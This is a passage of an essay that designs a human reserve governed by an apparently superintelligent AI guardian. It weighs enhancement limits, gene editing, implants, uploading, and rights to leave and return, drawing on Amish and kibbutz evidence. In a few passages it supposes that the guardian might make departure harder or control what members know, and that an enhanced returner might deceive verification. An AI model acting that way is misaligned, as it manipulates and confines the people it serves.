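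Founders can settle the question by choosing a numerical limit. If the limit is half his neurons, the man loses his membership at about the 43-billionth replacement, though neither he nor his wife notices any difference that day. The law often sets such limits. A girl may vote on her eighteenth birthday but not the day before, though she has learned nothing overnight. Few people mind because she only has to wait, whereas the man would lose his home and could not regain it by waiting. A human official might also overlook a few million neurons, but a guardian ordered to apply the limit would count them.

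So the founders could draw a sharp line, but they would have to admit that it marks no real difference between the people on either side. They could reduce the harm by introducing the consequences in stages. The man might need a yearly examination after a quarter of his neurons had gone, lose his vote on the reserve's defences after half, and have to leave only after three-quarters, with a year's notice and a severance payment. Each stage would still begin at a sharp line, and residence is hard to divide because he either lives on the reserve or does not.

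### What doctors can already change

Nobody can yet replace a brain in this way, but gene-edited children and patients with implants already exist. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Three children were born in all, and he went to prison for three years. The New York Times (2026) reports that he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV and that he now describes them as healthy, though nobody has evaluated them independently.

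In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing donated embryos with a more precise method, base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA and changes a single letter. The team altered genes that affect cholesterol and fetal haemoglobin, in some experiments both at once. In the team's 2020 CRISPR experiment, the repair had failed in about half the embryos, and some had lost a whole chromosome. The researchers found no such extensive damage this time. Egli told The New York Times that three or four genes could probably be changed together, "maybe even five".

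The embryo-editing method is not ready for patients. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* reports that the embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editing machinery as RNA, and survived only when it used a protein. Most of the embryos were mosaics, with the edit in some cells and not in others. Mosaicism would complicate the genome test for a guardian, because a cheek swab could look normal even if the person carried the edit in the liver or the brain.

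American law does not allow a clinic to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since December 2015, Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, from accepting applications for such trials, according to the agency, as quoted by Annas (2021) in *Genome Editing 2020*. The barrier therefore depends on Congress renewing it. Annas calls attempts to regulate this kind of editing "disastrously unsuccessful" so far. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after criticism from scientists, lawyers and patient advocates, and that a national dialogue began a wider consultation in October 2026. In the same month, *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing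 advances* (2026) reported that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson had called for enforceable international rules.

Companies are going ahead with research on editing embryos' genes. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. By September the new company was testing its technology for repairing disease genes, as Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

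Brain implants are further along. In March 2026, China's regulator cleared one made by Neuracle for clinical use, which Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* calls a world first for a system of its kind. Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 30 people by November, when the FDA let it begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application for approval. The device turns the brain activity behind an intended movement into computer commands (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). It is still investigational, and completing the trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it.

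### Why a medical exception does not settle it

Founders might try to avoid these problems by allowing treatment and forbidding enhancement, which would make Ruth's first implant legal and an office worker's illegal. This works only if the definition of enhancement excludes treatment, and not every definition does. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, reports that the philosopher John Harris counts any change for the better as enhancement, which would include curing a disease.

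An implant fitted as a treatment can also become an enhancement. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a patient whose implant, made by the company Cortec, supports his recovery from a stroke and also lets him control a computer by thought. Both uses are medical for him. If he recovered fully and kept the computer control, he would have an ability that his healthy neighbours lacked, without any further surgery.

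Prevention is even harder to classify. Egli's embryos carried no disease mutation in the genes his team changed. Lowering a healthy child's cholesterol for life might prevent a heart attack at sixty, and He Jiankui's edit was meant to prevent an infection the children did not have. A vaccine also gives a healthy person resistance she was not born with, and hardly anyone would expel her from a reserve for it.

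The medical need for embryo editing is small, which gives companies a reason to look beyond it. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would pass the disorder to every embryo. In sub-Saharan Africa, perhaps thousands of couples would pass sickle cell disease to every embryo. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that curing disease offered little benefit and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies.

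The medical exception fails when replacement is gradual. Suppose each of the man's neurons was dying when his doctors replaced it. Every step was treatment, so the rule permits every step, and he ends up with an artificial brain that a machine may be able to copy. The exception depends on why a doctor acted, but founders worried about safety need to know what the patient can do afterwards. Illness is still a good reason for leniency. Ruth could get time to switch off her new features because she was ill, but her illness would not determine whether she was over the limit.

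### A fixed limit or the guardian's judgement

The reserve could limit enhancement with a bright-line rule, like a speed limit of 50 km/h, or with a standard, like an order to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule might forbid any implant that lets its user write more than 100 words a minute. A standard might forbid changes that make a person "substantially more powerful than an unenhanced human" and leave the guardian to judge each case.

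The standard could be more accurate than the rule, because a guardian could consider that Ruth is ill, that she never asked for the update and that writing letters quickly threatens nobody. The rule would treat her like a man who bought the fastest implant he could find to dominate his neighbours. It would also lead manufacturers to sell implants that wrote 99 words a minute, just under the limit, while clever buyers looked for powers the rule didn't cover.

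Ruth can find out what the rule requires before she has the operation. If the guardian says she wrote 104 words a minute, she can ask a technician to measure her speed again. To challenge a decision under the standard, she would have to show that a superintelligent AI had weighed the evidence badly, perhaps including thousands of observations that no human could check. Her neighbours might also refuse useful treatment because they could not tell how the guardian would regard it.

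Human courts make standards more predictable by publishing their reasons and following earlier decisions. A guardian could do the same and also give binding answers in advance, as some tax authorities do. Ruth could ask about an operation before agreeing to it, but she could not have asked about an update that arrived overnight. The reserve would therefore also need a grace period in which members could reverse changes they had not chosen.

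The founders could combine the two approaches by listing things that never disqualify anyone, such as inherited traits, disabilities and edits made before birth, and letting the guardian use its judgement only on the rest, with a human court to hear appeals. If expulsion is permanent and no such court exists, a cruder rule is probably safer than a more accurate standard, because people can at least see where the rule goes wrong and argue for a better threshold.

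### A treaty that bans acts

A reserve could also forbid certain procedures without testing anyone. In September 2001 a conference at Boston University ended with a roundtable on a draft treaty, which Annas and colleagues published the following year as the "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Its first article would require states to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm that had been intentionally given a heritable change. The second would do the same for cloning. States would also have to oversee fertility clinics, and they could not opt out of individual articles. The treaty defines "embryo", "somatic cell" and "reproductive cell" but not "human".

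The draft does not need a test for who counts as an unenhanced human, because the offender is whoever starts the pregnancy. A reserve that followed this model could prosecute the clinic and let the edited girl stay, without the guardian ever having to decide whether she was human. The approach works less well for adults, since the draft does not cover brain implants, gene therapy in body cells or uploading. It also does not say what to do about a child whose parents had her edited legally outside the reserve and who now wants to come in.

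The Oviedo Convention, a binding 1997 Council of Europe treaty, also regulates acts. Article 13, which Charo quotes, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The boy in Philadelphia could have his treatment under that article, but the girl's parents could not have had her mutation repaired, however serious the disease.

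Annas and colleagues wanted a ban because they feared that cloning would lead scientists to try to make better children, and that success might produce a new species or subspecies. They thought its members would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", while ordinary humans might see the danger and kill them first. They concluded that this "predictable potential for genocide" makes such experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They added that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humanity without a decision by a body that represents everyone.

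Annas and colleagues cite one reply from the writer Gregory Stock, who thought such a treaty would fail because each country could profit by breaking it and capturing the market. A guardian able to watch every clinic would remove that obstacle.

Charo rejects the idea that human rights depend on a particular genome, because the human genome has never stopped changing and in many people includes Neanderthal DNA. She also compares current fears with earlier predictions about reproductive technology. In the 1970s people worried that prenatal testing would make life worse for children born with Down's syndrome, but institutional care declined and inclusion increased. That record is encouraging about parents and public attitudes, but it is weaker evidence about much more capable beings, because none of those technologies created such beings.

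Kornienko doubts that enhanced people would unite against everyone else, because parents would want different things for their children and today's mathematicians and athletes have not formed supremacist movements. But mathematicians depend on other people for food, housing and protection, and a group that no longer needed others might behave differently. She also accepts that the public could treat enhanced people as a separate kind without any biological basis, as racists have treated other groups. People have enslaved and killed members of their own species, and an official test that sorted people into humans and others could encourage the attitude that the draft treaty was meant to prevent.

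### Could editing create a second human species?

Rueda thinks radical enhancement could, over a very long time, make enhanced people a separate species. He lists three things that usually hold a species together: shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. Radical enhancement could weaken the last two, for example by adding genes from other animals, until enhanced and unenhanced people could no longer have viable children together.

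Kornienko considers it extremely unlikely that enhanced people will become a new species unless a government controls reproduction. Any two people differ at about 3 million letters of DNA, or one in every 1,000, while a human and a Neanderthal differ at about three in every 1,000. She takes two in 1,000, or 6 million letters, as a generous threshold for a new species. Enhanced people would need about 3 million differences beyond the usual 3 million. If parents changed five letters in each generation, that would take 600,000 generations, or about 15 million years. Better tools would shorten the time, but parents would still need a reason to make millions of changes.

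Whether enhanced and unenhanced people have children together matters more than how many DNA letters differ between them. Kornienko describes finches that reached a new Galápagos island and bred with the local birds. Their offspring had larger beaks, failed to attract local mates and bred only with one another, so a separate group had formed within two generations. Enhanced people might likewise lose interest in everyone else, though she expects some would still marry out. Scientists could also edit the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other, but parents would have no reason to choose an edit that kept their child from having children with most people.

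The remaining possibility is physical separation, which she thinks would have to last about a million years with natural evolution alone, or perhaps a thousand with editing, a figure she calls "a wild guess". She dismisses this possibility because enhanced and unenhanced people in the modern world would go on meeting and marrying. But a guardian that kept enhanced people out of the reserve for a thousand years, and never let their descendants return, would provide the isolation she assumes nobody could maintain.

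## The case for a right to leave and to return

Every membership test misclassifies some people, and some of those it classifies correctly will come to dislike the limits it holds them to. Both problems do less harm if members can leave on decent terms and come back. Since the early 1990s, political philosophers have argued about how far the freedom to leave a group can excuse the way it treats its members. They had in mind religious and ethnic minorities inside liberal states, such as the Amish, the Hutterites and strict Orthodox Jewish communities, whose members can leave by moving to the next town. If a reserve covered the whole Earth, leaving would require a spacecraft or a new kind of body.

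### Whether an open gate is enough

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies almost entirely on the right to leave. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each community may live by its own beliefs, however unequal, as long as it does not enslave its members or hold them by force. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) quotes him as calling the right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right". In his view, any other right either derives from it or is for the community to grant.

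Kukathas bases his view on respect for conscience. Some people sincerely reject the ideal of choosing one's own way of life, and a government that imposed it would make them live against their beliefs. His example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a village, who has never wanted to live anywhere else and may not know that she could. He counts her as free because nobody would stop her from leaving. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) quotes his concession that such an order could contain female genital mutilation and would leave children at the mercy of their groups. On his principle, a reserve could ban books about uploading, and its members would still be free if the guardian let out anyone who asked.

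Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, agreed that the right to leave must override any right of the group. But in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) she argued that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and grow up with little confidence that they could live any other way. A sister and brother may have the same legal right to leave, but only he has the education, money and self-respect to use it.

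Baccarini and Perhat side with Okin and offer a counterpart to Fatima named Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but does not know that alternatives exist. Telling her about them would not be enough, because she might die on the journey, and if she survived she would arrive without the skills to support herself. Kukathas responds to complaints about how much people lose by leaving with the example of an employer who raises a worker's pay. The worker then has more to lose by leaving, and nobody objects. Baccarini and Perhat answer that the employer has only made staying more attractive, while Meliha's community has made all her alternatives miserable by deliberate policy.

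Contentment is also weak evidence if somebody else controls what members know. In another of their cases, a judge called Meghan condemns a person in good faith because an intelligence agency has kept relevant evidence from her. She follows her own judgement but reaches the result the agency wanted. A guardian that chose what members heard about life outside would have the same power over them. According to Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, many philosophers infer that a member who could leave but stays must value belonging more than an end to harsh treatment. Founders might likewise read a low departure rate as approval.

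### What a leaver may have to lose

Brian Barry, a liberal critic of multiculturalism, accepted that groups may be autocratic and unequal but limited what they may do to people who leave. In an extract from his *Culture and Equality*, reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike 2003), he says that a church may give its members orders if the worst penalty for disobeying is expulsion, but that people who leave or are expelled must not suffer "gratuitous losses".

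Elsewhere in the book he sorts the losses into three kinds. A woman who leaves the Catholic Church can no longer take communion, which is an intrinsic cost that no government could remove. Her old friends are within their rights if they stop inviting her to dinner, which is an associative cost. If her employer sacks her for leaving, that is an external cost, which the group has no right to impose.

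Only some of Moravec's terms look justified by this standard. Leavers lose the right to live on Earth, which follows from his aim of keeping very powerful minds at a distance. Losing the vote can follow from losing residence, and the severance payment replaces the pension. But leavers also lose their legal standing, needlessly, since it threatens nobody. Without it, Owen could not even sue a cousin who had cheated him.

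Leslie Green, a philosopher of law, doubts that a right to leave a group can replace its members' other rights. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, observes that churches, universities and families impose restrictions that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Few people would let a government censor newspapers just because its citizens are free to emigrate. Kukathas points out that people may freely take large risks, but Green thinks the relevant question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that its members need no other rights.

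A reserve holds territory and enforces laws, so it resembles a state more than a church, and leaving it could be riskier than emigrating from any country. Its members would therefore need fair hearings, free speech and protection from abuse while they stayed, however freely the founders let them leave.

### Leaving and protesting

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this debate much of its vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who dislikes a product can switch to another firm (exit) or complain (voice). Easy exit tends to weaken voice, since people who can switch have little reason to argue. But having no exit weakens it too, because a manager can ignore customers who have nowhere else to go. Okin applied the point to marriage, where a wife who cannot afford to leave has less say at home.

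Exit can also strengthen voice, as Hirschman later concluded from the fall of East Germany. In 1989 thousands of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary, and their departure encouraged people who stayed to march against the government.

Threatening to leave works only if the other side would mind losing the person. A firm loses revenue when its customers leave, and East Germany lost doctors and engineers. In Moravec's economy robots do the work, so if Owen left, the reserve would make one payment and save a lifetime's pension. A guardian ordered to preserve a large human population would have more reason to keep people, but it could do so by making departure harder instead of improving the reserve.

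Departures would also change the electorate. Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining firm, which then loses its best critics. In a reserve that votes on its own rules, members who want looser limits on enhancement would be the most likely to leave. Ruth, who wants to keep both her implant and her home, would lose some allies every year, and the remaining voters might tighten the limits.

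Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, objects to treating communities as if members could leave them as easily as shops. A woman who leaves a minority community may lose her property, custody of her children and most of the people she knows. Zucker proposes "gradational" exit, in which a member can withdraw from one practice or tradition without giving up the rest of her life in the community. Zucker also wants governments to remove obstacles they helped create, such as unequal access to welfare and legal aid.

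Ruth might opt out of the limit on implants in this way, and in return accept regular inspections or give up her vote on defence. Owen might live in a mixed zone next to the reserve, like the one in Tegmark's libertarian utopia. Some intermediate arrangements would be unsafe, but each one that a reserve can offer means that someone doesn't have to choose between obeying every rule and going into exile.

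### A way in on the other side

In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) argues that philosophers have focused on people's right to leave a group when they should have focused on how those who leave can enter the society outside. One of her cases is Franky, a teenager who stopped believing the teachings of a polygamous sect in the American West and left. Nobody stopped him, but he lost most of his ties to his family, had no training or contacts to help him join the society outside, and fell into substance abuse.

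Ben-Porath proposes that the state protect a narrow right of exit by enforcing the ordinary law against abuse and forced marriage. Beyond that, it would leave the group alone and build "entrance paths" for adults and older teenagers who want to leave. Some American states, for example, recognise certain runaway minors as legally independent, so that they can get a job or medical care without a guardian's consent. Ben-Porath would add adult education, job training, help with housing and banking, and support for associations of former members. She compares leavers to immigrants, who need much the same services.

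She also argues that the wider society should pay, because it is the side that values free movement between groups, and it gains a member while the group loses one. In a reserve, this would mean that outsiders fund the leavers. Their money could grow with the economy that the leaver was joining, whereas Earth's slower economy has to cover Moravec's severance payment.

Entrance paths do little for someone like Meliha, who has never heard of the place they lead to. They also need a host to receive the people who leave. A government helped Franky, though badly, but Moravec's leavers would arrive among competing Exes with no government. Founders who wanted to give members a real right to leave would have to find a host before the first member asked to go, and agree with it on who would give newcomers legal standing, somewhere to live and time to learn.

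### Five conditions and Moravec's bargain

The political theorist William Galston set four conditions for a meaningful right to exit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* summarises. A person must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be fit to take part in another way of life. Okin's point about resources and Ben-Porath's about the receiving society fill out the list. Human-rights monitors have supplied a further condition by criticising governments that punish the families of people who apply to leave. For a reserve, the conditions come to five:

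- **Knowledge of the outside.** Members can learn what life is like there from sources that the guardian does not control.
- **Means.** They have the money, transport and skills to go.
- **A habitable destination.** Somewhere safe will take them in.
- **Capacity to choose.** They can weigh the decision, and nobody has manipulated them into wanting one answer.
- **No penalty on those left behind.** Relatives who stay keep their income, their standing and their contact with the leaver.

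Moravec's bargain gives members fairly good access to knowledge, because they can take holidays anywhere in the solar system and see the homesteads for themselves. But robot companies would presumably run the trips, and he expects such companies to steer their customers' minds.

People need the means to leave, but the severance payment shrinks in value. Also, a woman who finds life on Earth stifling but wants to stay biologically as she is has no stated claim to the payment, so the bargain gives dissenters a reason to alter themselves.

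The worst problem for people who leave is their destination. Kukathas himself wrote, in a passage Ben-Porath quotes, that the most important condition for a substantive freedom to leave is a wider society open to people who want to join it. Those who leave in Moravec's scenario would find no such society among the Exes.

The difficulty with Moravec's hedge is the copy's capacity to choose, because the copy has been altered to prefer staying and can no longer want to leave, though he is allowed to. Fagan quotes Kukathas as writing that a person's preferences have "no bearing on whether or not he is free", so on his theory the altered copy is free. Under Galston's condition about brainwashing, the copy is not free, even though the original man agreed to the alteration. Kukathas's definition therefore gives people little protection once somebody can edit their wishes directly.

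Robot companies pay for the pensions, so relatives who stay would keep theirs, and Ruth would not go hungry if Owen left. But she might lose all contact with him. Moravec rules out help from home and does not say whether calls or visits could continue.

Someone also has to enforce conditions like these. Baccarini and Perhat discuss the philosopher Michael Otsuka's version of the archipelago, which would allow illiberal communities only if they taught their young people to make informed choices and equipped them to leave without endangering their welfare. They think it would be unstable, because leaders who want their community to survive will not keep funding an education that leads its members to leave. A guardian could hold leaders to this duty, and would have no position of its own to protect. But if its founders had also told it to preserve the community, it would have the leaders' motive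 and far more power. Its instructions would therefore need to rank the exit conditions above population size.

### When leaving changes the leaver

Fagan distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain its members. It can forbid an option, penalize it, for instance with banishment, or shape a person so deeply that leaving would make her someone else. He illustrates the last with Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands. Dutch law let them divorce violent husbands, but many had grown up believing that a woman became an adult by marrying, and a divorced woman had no respected place in the community. Fagan accepts that a culture need not make up the whole of a person, but he claims that some women experience theirs that way and that a legal right to leave cannot help them much.

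Owen would be leaving in order to change who he is, which for those women was a drawback of leaving. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014), starting with an invitation to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they also say you cannot understand it while you are human. Paul argues that you cannot know what the new life is like until you have it, and that having it may change what you care about. You therefore cannot decide in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much you would like it. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover the new life, whatever it turns out to be like.

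Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has replied that a person can treat her future enjoyment as one more uncertainty and estimate it from other people's reports. Paul worries that someone who decides by statistics about strangers is no longer making the choice her own. Reports from uploads would also be suspect, because a clinic that can run a mind can also adjust it. A thousand uploads might say they are content because uploading is pleasant, or only because the clinic made them say so.

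Ignorance of this kind cannot justify a ban. People have children, emigrate and lose their faith without knowing what it will be like, and free societies let them. But changes differ in how much a person can undo. A miserable emigrant can fly home, and Ruth can switch off her new software, but nobody could put Owen back into a brain that the scan had destroyed. When a change is reversible, a right to return makes ignorance much less dangerous, because people can try the change and then decide whether to keep it.

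Owen also faces a risk that ordinary emigrants don't, because the person who arrives may not be him. On a psychological view of personal identity, he survives if his memories, character and plans continue in the program. On a biological view, he is a living human animal, so he cannot survive as a program. David Chalmers considered both views in *The Singularity* (2010) and thought that replacing a brain gradually, while its owner stayed conscious, was the most likely way to preserve the person. After a sudden, destructive scan, Owen has emigrated if the psychological view is right, but if the biological view is right, he has died and the reserve has paid his severance to someone else who has his memories.

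A reserve could let adults take that chance, as many countries let people refuse life-saving treatment. But it could not honestly describe the procedure as travel. The clinic would have to tell Owen that he might die, and his consent would have to cover that possibility.

### One Owen leaves and one stays

If the scan leaves his brain intact, two people remember walking into the clinic. They can be in different places and disagree, so they are different people and cannot both be the man who walked in. Derek Parfit worked through such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that people should care about the continuation of their memories, intentions and character rather than about identity. On his view, these can continue in two people at once.

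This may not comfort Owen, the man in the clinic, who wanted to leave and is still there. Each further scan would create another person who lives outside the reserve, but he would still wake up in the same room. To leave, he would have to travel in his own body or accept a destructive scan, despite the doubt about whether he would survive it. A reserve that offered only non-destructive copying would not give him a right to leave.

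The severance payment also becomes hard to justify. It compensates a member for giving up entitlements, and the man in the clinic has given up nothing. The upload has never lived in the reserve, unless Owen's past counts as his. Paying the upload would be more like giving him the start in life that parents owe a child. There is a case for that, because somebody decided to create him and he needs somewhere to run.

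Owen could settle most of this before the scan. Because he can expect to wake up in either position with the same memories, he has a reason to be fair to both men. He might give the house, the membership and the daily care of Ruth to the man who stays, and the money to the one who goes. Even with such an agreement, both men will want to see their mother, and neither has done anything to forfeit that.

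### The human right to leave and return

International law already pairs the right to leave with the right to return. Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to leave any country, including his own, and to return to his country". The Declaration is not a treaty, unlike the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which binds the states that have joined it.

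Article 12 of the Covenant protects the two rights differently. Everyone is free to leave any country, but a state may restrict this by law where necessary for national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. That list does not apply to return, for which the article provides that "no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of the right to enter his own country".

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, explained these provisions in its General Comment 27 (1999). It said that a person may leave for any purpose and for as long as he likes, including for good. It criticised governments for charging excessive passport fees, delaying documents unreasonably and expelling applicants' children from school. It read "arbitrarily" to mean that even a refusal allowed by law must be reasonable in the circumstances. The Committee thought few circumstances,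 if any, could make it reasonable to keep someone out of his own country.

"His own country" covers more than nationality. Stefan Nystrom was born in Sweden and came to Australia when he was less than a month old. He never became a citizen, and Australia deported him as an adult because of his criminal record. In 2011 the Committee decided that Australia was his own country, because his family, language and life were there. It had been stricter in 1996 with Charles Stewart, who moved from Scotland to Canada at seven. The majority held that Canada was not his own country, because it had offered him citizenship on reasonable terms and he had not taken it up.

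Owen could rely on Nystrom's case, since he grew up in the reserve and his mother lives there. The guardian would cite Stewart's case and add that Owen went further by signing away his membership. But each case concerned a living man whose identity nobody questioned. Before the right to return could help an upload, a court would have to accept that he was a legal person and the same person who left.

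Under the law, everyone may leave their country, but no other state has a general duty to let them in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who leaves one state has to find another that will accept her. Many people can, because there are nearly two hundred states to choose from. The lack of a duty to admit matters more for a reserve than for most countries, because a reserve that covered the Earth could fully respect the right to leave while its members had nowhere to go.

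### Refusing a changed leaver

The first argument for refusal is safety. Members joined, or stayed, on the understanding that nobody much more powerful would live among them. If people could enhance themselves outside and then come home, the limit would bind only those who could not afford the trip. Owen also agreed to the terms when he took the money, and some of his neighbours who wanted to upload stayed because they believed the terms were final.

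But if Paul is right, the man who accepted the terms could not have known what he was agreeing to. Legal systems refuse to enforce some promises that commit a person's whole life. John Stuart Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. Permanent exile is less extreme than slavery, but it too lets one decision override everything the person later learns. Refusing to let the man return also affects people who never agreed to the terms, such as Ruth, who would die without seeing her son.

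The weight of these arguments depends on why the reserve refuses. If it refuses Owen because his powers are dangerous, that reason lasts only as long as he has them. A returner who has removed his enhancements, or who will accept a body and abilities within the limits, no longer poses that danger. Excluding him anyway would punish him for having left, which is a gratuitous loss in Barry's sense and a deterrent to everyone still deciding whether to leave. The reserve can reasonably ask him to repay any unspent severance, and it can make him wait while someone checks what he has become. A bargain that people made in ignorance is not a good enough reason to permanently ban everyone who ever changed.

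One strong objection to a right to return is that nobody may be able to verify that a superhuman mind has really given up its powers, and a single successful deception could end the reserve. This risk supports short, supervised visits before residence, and it may support refusing the most powerful leavers altogether. But it doesn't justify turning Ruth away if she has spent a year outside with an implant that writes letters quickly.

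### Waiting periods and second confirmations

Some assisted dying laws require people to ask twice. Oregon requires two spoken requests at least 15 days apart and a written one, but since 2020 it has waived the wait for patients who would not live that long. Canada dropped its ten-day wait in 2021 for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. A destructive upload is at least as final as assisted dying, and on the biological view it is the same act, so a similar delay seems a modest precaution against decisions made in temporary distress or under sales pressure.

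Delay can also harm the leaver. If the Exes double their resources every year, a 15-day wait puts him about 3% further behind them, and a one-year wait halves his relative position. Relatives and officials can use the time to pressure him to stay. For Ruth, whose illness is progressing, a long wait might take away her chance to leave. The reserve could raise the payment to cover the delay and allow a medical exception like Oregon's.

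Baccarini and Perhat's discussion of Odysseus helps clarify who may impose a wait. Odysseus had his men tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them, and he stopped the crew's ears with wax. Kukathas uses the story to show that conscience can conflict with autonomy. Baccarini and Perhat point out that Odysseus chose his own ropes, whereas the crew may never have agreed to the wax. A member who asks the clinic to make her wait six months is choosing her own restraint, as Odysseus did. If the guardian imposes six months on everyone, it needs evidence that people regret quick decisions, and there will be none until somebody has uploaded. A wait of a few weeks would guard against impulse, but one of several years would mainly be a barrier.

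A second confirmation before the change shows that Owen still wants to go, but he knows no more about being an upload than he did the first time. Only a confirmation afterwards could draw on experience. That is simple enough for an implant, since Ruth could live with the new features for a year, inside or outside the reserve, and then keep them or switch them off. Owen's trial as an upload could not end that way, because switching him off would end a mind that might want to continue, even if he was unhappy or the man in the clinic had changed his mind. The reserve could instead keep a place open for him for a fixed number of years, so that he could apply to return if a suitable body ever became available.

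## Children and property in communities that people can leave

The Amish, the Hutterites and the Israeli kibbutzim have let members leave for generations, and researchers and courts have recorded who left and what they took with them. The Amish are Christian communities in North America that do without cars and much other modern technology. Hutterites, also Christian, farm in colonies that own everything in common. Kibbutzim are mostly secular villages whose members traditionally shared their incomes equally. A young Amish woman who leaves may lose much of her family life, and a Hutterite who leaves may lose everything he has helped to build.

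### How many Amish children stay

Most Amish children stay in the community. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026 and that at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Cory Anderson, a demographer interviewed by Penn State, says about 85% of people born Amish remain Amish. This share can differ from the share who join because a few people leave after joining. Anderson thinks fewer have left in recent years.

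Anderson's data come from directories that Amish settlements print for their own use. According to Amish America's *Study*, he and Stephanie Thiehoff combined 71 of them into a database of 263,158 people, covering about 90% of the North American Amish at the time. They found only 154 adults who had joined from outside in nearly a century.

In *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, Greksa and Korbin (2002) used the 1993 directory for the Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio to count how many of 3,768 adult children had left the Amish. About 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left, but only 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. The oldest group contained just 181 people, and some of the youngest, then aged 25 to 35, may have left later. The number counted as having left may also be too high, because it includes people whose parents had reported nothing about them. They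 made up 29% of the total who had supposedly left, and some had perhaps moved to another Amish settlement.

Departures fell while Amish men were moving from farming to factory and construction work, where many met more outsiders. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people who know the outside world better can judge it better, and that most prefer to stay. If that is right, a reserve would not need to hide the outside world to keep its members. But an earlier study of the Lancaster settlement in Pennsylvania found that non-farmers' children were 5.7 times as likely to leave as farmers' children, so contact may not have the same effect everywhere.

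Strict Amish groups keep more of their children than lenient ones. In Ohio in 2005, 97% of young people stayed in the very strict Andy Weaver group, 86% in the Old Order and 60% in the more relaxed New Order, according to *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*. One reason, according to the sociologist Donald Kraybill in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, is that conservative families tend to live in secluded places, and their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. A teenager from a progressive family already lives much as people do in similar churches that allow cars, so leaving is a smaller step.

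A reserve would differ from the outside world far more than an Amish farm differs from the next town, so on Kraybill's explanation few people would leave, even if many were unhappy.

People are also much more likely to leave if a brother or sister has left. In Geauga, at least one younger sibling left in 60% of families where the first-born had left, compared with 15% where the first-born had stayed. The older child may have shown the younger ones how to manage outside, or all the children may have been reacting to the same difficult home. If the older child's example is part of the reason, a reserve that cut off contact with leavers would reduce departures without making anyone more content.

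The evidence for Okin's argument that girls have a weaker practical right to leave is mixed. In Geauga, 8.5% of sons and 8.0% of daughters had left, but in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, men were about twice as likely to leave as women.

### The years before baptism

Amish people join the church through baptism, usually in early adulthood. The years before that, from about age 16, are called *rumspringa*, or "running around". Church rules do not yet bind the teenagers, and some try cars, alcohol and rock music, though many live at home and do none of these things. They then decide whether to be baptised.

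The penalty for leaving depends on whether a person has been baptized. Those who leave before baptism can expect less contact and support from their families, while those who leave afterwards face excommunication and shunning, which often cuts them off completely. Choy (2015), in *Religion and the Family*, offers an economic explanation of why the church gets involved in family matters. Relatives care too much about one another to report a broken promise, so the church has to watch for violations as well as punish them, although it knows less than the family does. A guardian could watch every household closely, so it would not have this disadvantage.

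Rumspringa, the period of relative freedom before young Amish people choose whether to become members, seems like a good answer to the complaint that people never agree to the community they are born into. Nobody becomes a member by default. A blog post on Econlib (2010) argues that an Amish girl who marries an Amish boy "knows what she's getting into", so her consent counts despite her upbringing. The post also asks whether it would matter if 90% of people were Amish. It probably would, because a girl who refused Amish life would have far fewer people to live among.

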